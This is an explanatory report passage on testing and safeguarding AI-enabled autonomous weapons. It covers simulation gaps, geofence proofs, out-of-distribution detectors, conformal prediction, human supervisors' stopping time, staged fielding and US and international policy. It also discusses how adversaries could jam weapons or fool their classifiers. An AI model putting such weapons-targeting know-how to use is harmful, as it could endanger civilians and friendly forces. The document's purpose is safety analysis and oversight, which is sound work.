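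A simulator contains only what its makers put into it. Suppose they left out the smoke from burning tyres, which appears in one real mission in 1,000 and causes a wrongful attack in half of those. The real failure rate from this cause would be 1 in 2,000 missions. But ten million simulated missions would produce no failures of this kind, and the rule of three would give an upper bound on that rate of about 1 in 3 million. Running more simulations would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

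Simulation can still reveal unexpected failures, because software can combine known elements in ways the modeller never pictured. If the simulator includes smoke, low sun and a parked bus, it may show that the weapon makes errors when all three are present. It is much less likely to reveal a problem with something it omits or models badly.

Testers look for such gaps by running the same scenario in the simulator and on a range. The guidebook says that when the results differ, the simulation's models or assumptions are usually at fault, so testers should fix them and repeat the earlier runs. These comparisons are expensive and provide little evidence about scenarios too dangerous to stage. The Pentagon's independent operational test office (DOT&E) rejected one test plan and one master plan in fiscal 2025 because there were not enough resources to validate the simulations. DOT&E's *FY 2025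 Annual Report* (2026) nevertheless treats simulation as essential, because live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible".

Modelling the enemy is especially difficult. DOT&E reports that intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for use in operational tests of recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships. A simulated enemy also tends to use the tricks its programmers know.

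### What a proof establishes

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, provided that someone can state exactly what has to be true. A geofence is a good candidate. In the earlier example of a drone flying towards a boundary, the margin was *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. A monitor checks this margin many times a second. The proof that the drone never crosses the boundary goes like this:

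1. The drone starts with *h* ≥ 0.
2. If the next command would leave *h* ≥ 0 at the end of the cycle, the monitor lets it through.
3. If not, the monitor orders full braking. The stopping distance then shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the boundary, so *h* stays the same.
4. In both cases, a cycle that starts with *h* ≥ 0 also ends with *h* ≥ 0. The margin therefore never becomes negative. Since *d* is at least as large as *h*, the drone never crosses.

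The argument holds for any command from the main controller, including commands no tester would think to try. Test flights could not establish this, no matter how many were completed without a failure.

But the proof covers only the *d*, *v* and *a* in the equations. If a tailwind or a worn part reduces the real braking power from 5 to 4 m/s², a drone at 30 m/s needs 112.5 m to stop instead of 90 m, and could end up 22.5 m outside the boundary. The computer also has to finish each check on time, and the code has to match the equations. Engineers can test the timing by running the software on the weapon's own processor in a simulation.

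The sensors are a bigger problem. If engineers allow for a position error of 5 m, as in the earlier geofence, they can prove only that the drone stays inside as long as the error never exceeds 5 m. Testers have to measure how often the error exceeds 5 m, so the rule of three applies again. To show that it happens in fewer than one mission in 10,000, they need about 30,000 missions in which it never happens. Even that record would be a poor guide to the next battle if an enemy can transmit false signals.

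A correct monitor can also hand control to a bad backup. The guidebook describes how experts used STPA, the hazard analysis method that starts from losses, before the flight test of an aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required safety reviews, but the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might not be safe.

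According to the guidebook, a validated monitor lets testers accept weaker evidence about the rest of the system. This is reasonable for dangers that the monitor covers, such as leaving the permitted area, but not for the choice of targets inside that area. Engineers can prove that a drone stops in time, but not that a classifier never mistakes a tractor for a tank, because they have no formula for which images show a tank.

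### Lessons from self-driving cars

Cummings's February 2026 paper offers some evidence about how many failures appear only in real use. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only two of the kinds of failure in the California crash data from 2023, missed detections and planning mistakes, which together made up 17% of crashes. The kinds of failure behind the other 83% emerged after the cars went onto public roads. These include the possible false detections described earlier, as well as mistakes in response to unexpected actions by other people, which alone made up 33% of crashes.

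Her main example of an unexpected action is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. It then moved to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. The car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the impact, but it sped up. Its developers could easily have simulated a pedestrian crossing the road without ever simulating one under the car.

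Cummings concludes that simulation alone cannot uncover hidden failures, and that governments should pay for physical test ranges and share testing protocols. She rejects a ban on AI in weapons as impractical, but argues that people need to certify these weapons properly beforehand because they can move too fast for people to supervise.

The 83% calls for some caution because it is a share of crashes, not of all possible failures. Developers may have prevented many of the crashes they anticipated, which would raise the share of surprises among those that still happened, even if there were few of them. Cummings also writes that researchers had long known that a car's sensors and software could detect obstacles that were not there. Developers may have been surprised by how often this caused crashes, rather than by the fact that it could happen.

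How well cars stand in for weapons is also debatable. Cars spend years on busy streets among human drivers, and many of the crashes happened because a driver behind did not stop in time. A munition that searches an empty desert for half an hour meets far fewer surprises. But the comparison may also understate the risk from weapons, because people rarely try to fool a car, its makers can collect data on the same streets every day, and its mistakes often cause only minor damage. On balance, the comparison supports the claim that real-world testing finds failures that simulation misses, but it can't be used to estimate how many failures to expect in a weapon.

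The part of the paper about generative AI relies on studies of GPT-4 and other models of that period to argue that such systems cannot reason reliably about space or mathematics. Those results no longer describe current models, but the paper's argument from the crash data does not depend on them.

### Test capacity in the United States

Cummings also criticises the US government for cutting its AI testing workforce. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give lawmakers and the Secretary of Defense an independent view of whether weapons work. The military services run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports on the results.

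In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. At the time, 106 of the posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his memo, Hegseth said the office had "redundant, non-essential" functions, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. The order also ended contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had long provided technical analysis, lost all its work for the office.

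The office has since regained some staff. Appendix tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, show 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. They also show that DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not explain all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise, and that there were gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps are worrying for autonomous weapons because their monitors and geofences depend on signals that an enemy can jam or fake. GAO concluded that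 weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not confirm a case of this, which would be hard to do now that fewer people are looking for the shortfalls.

Hegseth has defended faster fielding by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is partly right, because soldiers can also die waiting for a better weapon. But if a weapon has a fault that makes it attack the wrong people, skipping tests means the fault is discovered in battle instead of on the test range.

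Testing had serious gaps even before the cuts. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to the previous nine years. The reasons for the shortfalls included unrealistic test ranges and differences between the systems tested and those troops received. The office also wants better ranges for uncrewed systems and a simulated range for testing the software and hardware of autonomous ones.

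Official guidance has become more detailed. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the guidebook on autonomous systems in September. The 2024 manual for operational testing is more demanding, but it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. DOT&E now plans to overhaul its policies and manuals to support faster acquisition, so these requirements may change. DOT&E also says that measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis, and it plans to study where the recent cuts have left gaps.

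Outsiders will find it harder to follow the results. By August 2026, DOT&E had removed its public reports from its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is plausible, because an enemy who knows how a weapon fails can try to make it fail. But two members of Congress objected that publication helps get critical deficiencies fixed before they injure or kill service members.

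## Measures that do not depend on foreseeing the failure

Tests cannot show that a weapon is free of failures nobody has thought of, so a force also needs measures that work without knowing what the failure will be. Designers can program a weapon not to attack when its sensor readings are unfamiliar. If it attacks the wrong target anyway, a person may be able to stop it before it attacks many more. A force that fields only a few weapons at first will also have few in use when a new fault appears.

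### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Paul Scharre, CNAS, 2016) describes an experiment in which neural networks gave confidence scores above 99.6% to images that look to people like static or wavy lines. Engineers therefore often add a separate detector for inputs that differ from the training data.

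Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested such a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Most of the researchers work for the US Navy or Air Force. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers run a set of reference images, similar to the training images, through the classifier. For each one they record the output of the network's last hidden layer, a list of 256 numbers that sums up what the network has extracted from the image.
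2. They scale each list to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
3. They compute the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour among the others.
4. They set a threshold that only 1% of these distances exceed.
5. In use, the software computes the distance from each new image to the nearest reference image. If the distance is above the threshold, it labels the new image unfamiliar.

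The researchers trained the classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. The table shows the share of images the detector rejected for each of four versions of the classifier.

| Test images | Labelled unfamiliar | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1–2% | High |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | High |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | Lower |
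| Real, from a much higher angle | 82–96% | Lower |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct answer exists |
| Pure noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

The detector easily identified images unrelated to the task. But it rejected many of the clean simulated images, which the classifier handled well, and accepted most of the real ones, on which the classifier made more mistakes. On the high-angle images, the version with the most rejections was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity cannot be used to measure how well a classifier is working.

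A weapon that stops when it meets unfamiliar inputs may be safer than one that doesn't. The right next step depends on the machine. Marron and colleagues suggest general rules for a machine that cannot make sense of its situation, such as slowing down and gathering more information. Their example is a factory vehicle that gently pushes an unknown object to find out whether it is an empty box. A loitering munition could circle for a second look, ask its operator, or leave the object alone.

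### How much the detectors miss

Researchers usually compare detectors by setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then counting how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Müller and Hein (2025) did this in *Mahalanobis++* for 44 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their detector measures how far an image is from the centre of the nearest category, adjusted for how widely images in the categories usually vary. On average, 34.9% of unfamiliar images passed, compared with 42.5% for an older version of the method. With the best network, 17.7% passed.

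Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are of a kind missing from its training data. The average detector misses about 7 of the 20 and flags the other 13, along with 49 familiar objects. If the weapon refers every flagged object to its operator, almost four in five referrals will be familiar objects, and the operator may start to approve them without looking carefully.

Unfamiliar objects that resemble targets are the most likely to be attacked by mistake, and they can also be the hardest to recognize as unfamiliar. With the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), 18.2% of texture photographs passed as familiar, but so did 60.9% of images in a set chosen to be closer to the known categories. The choice of network matters a lot, however. With their best network, Müller and Hein got the rate on that closer set down to 18.4%.

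*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem has no easy fix. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories. The researchers trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could pick out dogs. Given a random dog image and a random image from the trained categories, the detector would rank the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The features that separate cats from trucks separate dogs from trucks just as well, so the network places dogs among the cats. A network that learned to separate tanks from cars by the tanks' tracks might place a bulldozer among the tanks.

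A detector may also never examine the object that matters. Many systems first draw a box around each object they recognise, and the detector then scores only what is inside the boxes. According to *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), most methods for spotting unfamiliar objects have this limitation. If the software draws no box around a group of people sheltering behind a tank, the detector cannot flag them as unfamiliar.

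### When such detection cannot be learned

Some of these limits are mathematical. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data for every possible pairing of the two. Learning here means that the algorithm's errors shrink towards the lowest possible level as the training data grows. One obstacle is that the same reading can come from either kind of data. They conclude that engineers should not expect any one detector to work everywhere.

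Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that removing the overlap is not enough. Any training set is finite, so infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar fit it equally well. Whichever boundary the algorithm learns will be badly wrong in some of the situations that could have produced those training examples.

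The result is better if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance *τ* from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept the inputs within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rejects hardly any familiar ones. But nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough, unless the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size.

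Detectors may still be useful despite these theorems, since real data may be much easier to handle than the worst case. But a guarantee requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs. For a weapon, *τ* would describe the minimum visual difference between a tank and a bulldozer, or anything else missing from the training data. Engineers can guess this distance, but doing so takes some of the foresight the detector was meant to replace.

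### A guarantee that needs familiar conditions

Conformal prediction is a way to attach a guarantee to any classifier. Instead of one category, the software gives a list of categories that could be right, and the guarantee is that the list contains the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. The simplest version works like this:

1. Engineers collect labelled calibration images that the classifier did not train on.
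2. They score how badly the true category fits each image, for example as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave it.
3. They set a threshold. With 99 images and a target of 90%, it is the 90th lowest score.
4. For each new object, the software lists every category whose score is no higher than the threshold.

A weapon could be set to attack only if "tank" is the only category on the classifier's list. A poor classifier would often produce long lists, so the weapon would often not fire.

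If the new object comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, the score of its true category is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is an average over all objects. If a weapon examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks, the guarantee allows 1,000 wrong lists. All 1,000 could be for tractors, with "tank" as the only entry.

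The proof also requires the new objects and the calibration images to come from the same distribution, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls the main assumption behind the guarantee. The distributions can differ even if the objects in each category look the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that changing only the mix of categories in a test set broke the guarantee.

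A change in the share of difficult scenes can do the same, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. Suppose 80% of the calibration images show desert, where the list is right 98% of the time, and 20% show woodland, where it is right 58% of the time. The average is 90%. If the force then flies 80% of its missions over woodland, the average falls to 66%, although neither landscape has changed.

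Real drops can be much larger. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, examined eight prediction tasks in supply-chain data, using calibration data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and later test data. The target for every task was 90% correct lists, but the share of correct lists fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests detected a distribution shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the measured shift was almost useless for predicting which tasks would fail badly. How heavily a model relied on a single input was a better predictor, though it worked much less well for neural networks. Supply chains are very different from weapons, but the finding agrees with the radar experiment that detecting a change in conditions does not necessarily show whether the change matters.

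### Stopping a weapon that has gone wrong

A human supervisor does not need to know in advance why a weapon might fail. Scharre treats the supervisor mainly as a fail-safe who often cannot prevent the first mistake but can limit how many follow. The possible damage depends on the warhead, how long the failure goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how large an area it can reach.

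Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every 15 seconds, and its supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice and stop it. After the first wrongful attack, about 60 / 15 = 4 more follow. More generally, if *N* weapons fail together, each attacks every *t* seconds and has *m* shots left, and the supervisors need *T* seconds, then

Further wrongful attacks ≈ *N* × (the smaller of *T* / *t* and *m*)

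| Situation | *N* | *t* | *T* | *m* | Further wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor | 1 | 15 s | 60 s | 10 | 4 |
| Slower weapon | 1 | 60 s | 60 s | 10 | 1 |
| Supervisor takes five minutes | 1 | 15 s | 300 s | 10 | 10 |
| Twenty weapons with the same fault | 20 | 15 s | 60 s | 10 | 80 |

Slowing the weapon to one attack a minute helps as much as cutting the supervisor's response time to 15 seconds, and is probably much easier to achieve. In the third row, the weapon runs out of ammunition before anyone stops it. The formula assumes that there are always more wrong targets within reach, so limiting the area where the weapon can operate also reduces these numbers. A built-in cap on the number of attacks reduces them too.

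Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same faulty radar-seeking sensor. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong one. A Harpy can spend over two and a half hours searching for a radar. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but its operators may be unable to recall others already in the air. A reusable drone that fires on its own could keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each shot, they could withhold approval after seeing one bad result.

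This also explains what people contributed when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The crews did not prevent either loss, but Scharre argues that they regained control quickly enough to prevent a series of losses. There were further opportunities for error, such as the day after a Patriot destroyed the British Tornado, when another battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

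### Identical copies fail together

Scharre worries most about the last row of the table. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so a condition that makes one fail can make them all fail, and an enemy who discovers how to trick one can trick the rest. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, because two people in the same situation may decide differently.

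Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The expected number of failures is one whether or not the weapons share a fault, so an average failure rate doesn't show how likely many are to fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is less than one in ten million, but if they all share one fault, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail.

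Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testers had not found the fault, although they knew about the date line.

A force could reduce this danger by mixing weapons with different sensors and software. But testers would have to verify each version separately, and two networks trained on the same images may still share many mistakes. Staggering the missions takes less work. If no more than five of the 100 weapons are ever in the air together, a shared fault can affect only five before someone has a chance to ground the rest.

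### Whether supervisors notice in time

The accidents that Scharre reviews give mixed evidence about how quickly people notice and correct errors. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange readings, even though the crew had heard a bang. In 2009, the pilots of Air France 447 realised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing until it was too late, and all 228 people aboard died.

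People have also caught errors quickly. In 1999, an American crew over Serbia was steering a missile towards a supposed radar site when its camera picture became clear 12 seconds before impact. The target looked like a church, and with three seconds left a crew member diverted the missile into a field. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false, reasoning that a real first strike would have been much larger.

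The difference is probably due in part to what the people could see. The missile's camera showed the mistake directly, and Petrov could compare the warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy. The reactor operators had to work out the state of hidden valves from instruments, some of which were broken. Weapon supervisors are in a similar position to the reactor operators if their screen shows only the classifier's label, because they can't tell a real tank from a tractor mislabelled as one.

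The long delays may overstate the problem for weapons, since an operator can usually stop one on suspicion, without diagnosing the fault. The delays also come from famous accidents, and an operator who corrects an error in five seconds rarely becomes the subject of a report. A force can get better figures by adding unannounced false targets to exercises and timing how long its operators take to react.

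Supervisors also need a way to stop the weapon. On a ship they can cut its power, but a distant drone depends on a radio link and software, and an enemy who hacks the drone may also disable its stop command. Financial markets faced a similar problem of speed in May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices fall rapidly, whatever the cause. Weapon designers could copy this by making a weapon pause when it attacks faster than its users expected. However, a battlefield has no regulator who can make the other side pause too.

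### Starting small

Staged fielding means using a new weapon in small numbers, on short missions and in low-risk areas, and widening its use only as evidence accumulates. It limits how often an unforeseen failure can repeat before anyone responds, though it does not prevent the failure itself.

Fielding a new weapon in small numbers largely avoids repeats of an accident caused by a hidden fault, though it does not prevent the first one. Suppose the fault causes a wrongful attack once in 500 missions on average, and the force needs a week after the first wrongful attack to recognise the fault and ground the weapon. If 200 weapons each fly once a day, the first wrongful attack comes after about 2.5 days on average, and the 1,400 missions in the following week cause about 2.8 more. If only ten weapons fly each day, the first comes after about 50 days on average, and the 70 missions in the following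 week cause about 0.14 more.

A plan for the loitering munition might look like this:

| Stage | Missions | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten weapons, half an hour, open desert; an operator approves every attack | No wrongful request in 300 missions |
| 2 | The same, but the operator can only veto | No wrongful attack in 300 missions |
| 3 | The same, over farmland that planners have just checked | No wrongful attack in 300 missions |
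| 4 | Fifty weapons over the same farmland | Continued monitoring |

In the first stage, the operator can catch a mistake before it kills anyone. Each stage changes one thing, so if the weapon starts to fail, the force has a good idea where to look for the cause. Officials should set the conditions before the first flight, because a commander who has waited months for the weapon will be tempted to explain away a failure.

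At ten flights a day, each of the first three stages takes at least 30 days. By the rule of three, 300 missions without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 missions has about a 3% chance of appearing in any one stage.

Safety also conflicts with learning. An empty desert is a good place to begin because the weapon meets almost nothing it could wrongly attack, but for the same reason a clean record there is weak evidence that the weapon is safe elsewhere. Testers can partly make up for this by placing unmanned tractors, radiators and other decoys in the area. Moving from desert to farmland remains risky, no matter how many desert missions went well.

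### Records, reports and earlier settings

Staged fielding works only if someone notices the failures. For each engagement, a weapon should record its sensor readings, the classifier's scores, the active settings, the software version and any message from the operator. A munition that explodes on impact destroys its records, so it has to transmit them first, which it cannot do if an enemy is jamming it. The surviving records may therefore come mostly from the easiest missions.

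Near misses deserve the same attention as accidents, since they are more common and nobody has been hurt. Scharre describes organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, partly because they keep learning from near-accidents. One example is the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy introduced a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, and that one had not been certified under the programme. Submarines also changed in other ways over those decades, so the checks may not fully explain the improvement. Scharre doubts that many military communities and countries could apply such standards to all autonomous weapons.

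Sharing reports helps because rare faults are easier to see in a larger record. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 missions and three allies each fly 1,000, each has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Together they have a 95% chance of at least one sighting. If each ally has had one strange accident, each may dismiss it as bad luck, but someone who reads all three reports might recognise a pattern. Marron and colleagues similarly suggest that self-driving cars could share what they learn about unusual objects, so that the next car handles its first encounter better.

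Units and allies have reasons not to share reports, which may embarrass the unit, reveal a secret sensor or help an enemy who steals them. A force can reduce the risk of embarrassment by separating safety reports from discipline, and the other two risks by sharing a short description of the conditions and the error instead of the raw data. Allies must also record the same things in the same way, or nobody can match their reports.

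Once a force has traced a fault to an update, the quickest response may be to restore the earlier version. To do that, the force must have kept the old software, settings and test records, and practised reloading them. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. Sending the update to a small group first would have prevented most of the damage.

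The earlier version may also be dangerous. It still has whatever fault the update was meant to correct, and it was tested under conditions that may have changed. If the enemy has switched to new decoys since then, the safest choice may be to ground the weapon.

### How much foresight is still necessary

These measures require less foresight than listing failures does, but they still require some. Suppose a force has a munition that attacks T-72 tanks, and an ally joins the war with T-72s of its own, but nobody updates the target profile. The ally's tanks look exactly like those in the training data, so the detector does not flag them as unfamiliar. The conformal list contains only "tank", which is correct. The supervisor sees a T-72 on the screen and has no reason to intervene. The staged trials ended before the ally arrived. Incident reporting is the first measure that helps, and it begins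 only after the munition has hit a friendly tank.

Clustered radiators that an infrared sensor mistakes for people are an easier case for these measures. Their heat pattern might differ enough from the training images for the detector to reject it, a supervisor with an ordinary camera would see at once what they are, and trials near houses would probably include some. None of these measures requires anyone to have thought of radiators, but someone must still decide which sensors the supervisor needs and how much an object must differ from the training images before the weapon stops.

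A detector works only if the failure changes the readings it monitors. Supervision works only if the error is visible, the link works and there is enough time to intervene. Staged fielding works only if early missions resemble later ones and the first failure is not a catastrophe. That last condition may not hold for a weapon that could start a war by firing across a border. Testers can check some of these conditions without knowing what the next failure will be. For example, they can hide several known failures from the developers who build the detector, then count how many it catches. The count is only a guide to how well the detector will catch unforeseen failures, since known ones may be easier to detect.

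### The danger of holding fire

The main military objection is that cautious weapons can leave forces undefended. An enemy's newest missile is almost certain to be unfamiliar, so an air defence that did not fire at unfamiliar objects would be weakest against the most modern threats. Sailors died on the *Stark* and the *Hanit*, whose defences did not fire. An enemy could also exploit this caution by giving its tanks an odd shape or pattern so that the other side's munitions would not attack them.

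Short warning times make the problem worse. If a ship detects a missile 20 km away, the missile arrives in 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 22 seconds at 900 metres per second. A supervisor who needs 60 seconds to respond would barely have time to deal with the slower missile and could not respond in time to the faster one. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries had defences with automatic modes by 2016 because a large attack could overwhelm human operators. Staged fielding can also lead to deaths, since soldiers may die while a weapon that would have protected them is still flying short missions over a desert.

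The objection is right about missile defence, and Scharre accepts it. But it supports a specific exception, not a general rule that weapons should fire when in doubt. On a ship whose crew can switch the defence off, an unfamiliar object on a collision course could trigger an alarm, and the defence could fire if nobody responds in time. A loitering munition that meets an unfamiliar vehicle can usually fly on, because its user loses only a chance to attack.

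The same distinction can govern what an uncrewed vehicle does when it loses its radio link. Scharre describes three rules, the first of which, "fail-safe", lets the vehicle attack only targets that a person has already approved. "Fail-dangerous" also lets it defend itself with force, within limits. "Fail-deadly" lets it look for new targets as well. "Fail-dangerous" addresses much of the worry that the vehicle would be defenceless, without letting it search for targets, although it could still mistake a friendly aircraft for an attacker.

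Jamming also rarely forces a choice between full human control and full autonomy. Militaries can use links that resist jamming over short distances, so a person in a nearby aircraft could approve targets for drones flying ahead. The case for removing the human is weakest for weapons that attack people. Soldiers on foot move so slowly that the few seconds an operator needs to approve a shot make little difference to the defence.

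## What national policy and international talks require

Careful testing, retesting and staged fielding take time, and a military in a hurry may skip them unless somebody requires them. The United States has a detailed internal policy for this. Governments have discussed international rules for more than a decade but have so far agreed only on a non-binding text.

### The demands of Directive 3000.09

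The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a person who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon may be exercising enough judgment even without controlling it manually, and the appropriate level varies from weapon to weapon.

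Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". They cannot design a test for behaviour nobody has thought of, so this probably means studying odd results as well as counting passes and failures. The amount of evidence must match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A munition with a small warhead over open sea therefore needs less evidence than one that will fly near a town, but the directive gives no figures for either.

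A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator. A loitering munition that has lost track of its position cannot determine whether it is still inside its area, so it would have to stop or get operator input. If jamming blocked its link to the operator, it could only stop. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a three-hour search of 40 km² would meet this requirement if the commander intended it.

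After the first operational tests, testers have to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Each new operating state needs its own tests. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require a new test of the whole weapon. Suppose engineers program a drone to circle when it loses its satellite signal. Testers could examine the circling in a few flights. But the danger described earlier was that the drone would circle for 20 minutes and then resume its attack after civilians had arrived. Testers who looked only at the circling would miss this new transition from circling to attacking.

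Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. Adapting a desert munition for use in towns could therefore require new approval even if the software had hardly changed.

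Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. This exemption probably covers the Patriot and the Phalanx in their usual roles, though they still need testing and legal review. It is reasonable not to ask three senior officials to approve a familiar type of defence again. But most publicly recorded accidents involve these weapons, so the extra scrutiny goes to weapons whose faults are less well known.

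The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has responded with reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report any waiver, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

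### NSPM-11 and the 90-day revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its call to adapt commercial or open-source AI. He doubts that 90 days is enough time to analyse how the changes would affect American troops.

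Gallego worries mainly that weaker safeguards would lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argues that American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and that a government whose citizens had died in an accident might withdraw that access. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident deliberately, by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. An accident that is extremely rare by chance could therefore become likely.

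He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wrote the letter before any revision, so it is about the risks of a hasty update rather than a particular change.

The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and a revision may by now have replaced some of the 2023 requirements described above. The effect of any revision on safety depends on what it removes. Two rounds of approval by three officials take time and produce no new test data, although they give someone outside the programme a chance to refuse. The Pentagon could combine the rounds and keep the tests. Dropping the retesting of modified software would be much more dangerous, because the earlier test results might not apply to the changed weapon. Reducing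 the evidence needed for commercial software would also be much more dangerous, because its makers probably didn't build or test it for the battlefield.

Delay does harm too, as the cases of ships with inactive defences show. But a faster process could address this by approving a weapon early for only a few well-tested roles.

### The December 2025 draft

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings to draft elements of an "instrument". The group's mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty.

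The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It also lists measures that states "should" take:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out by itself;
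- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission;
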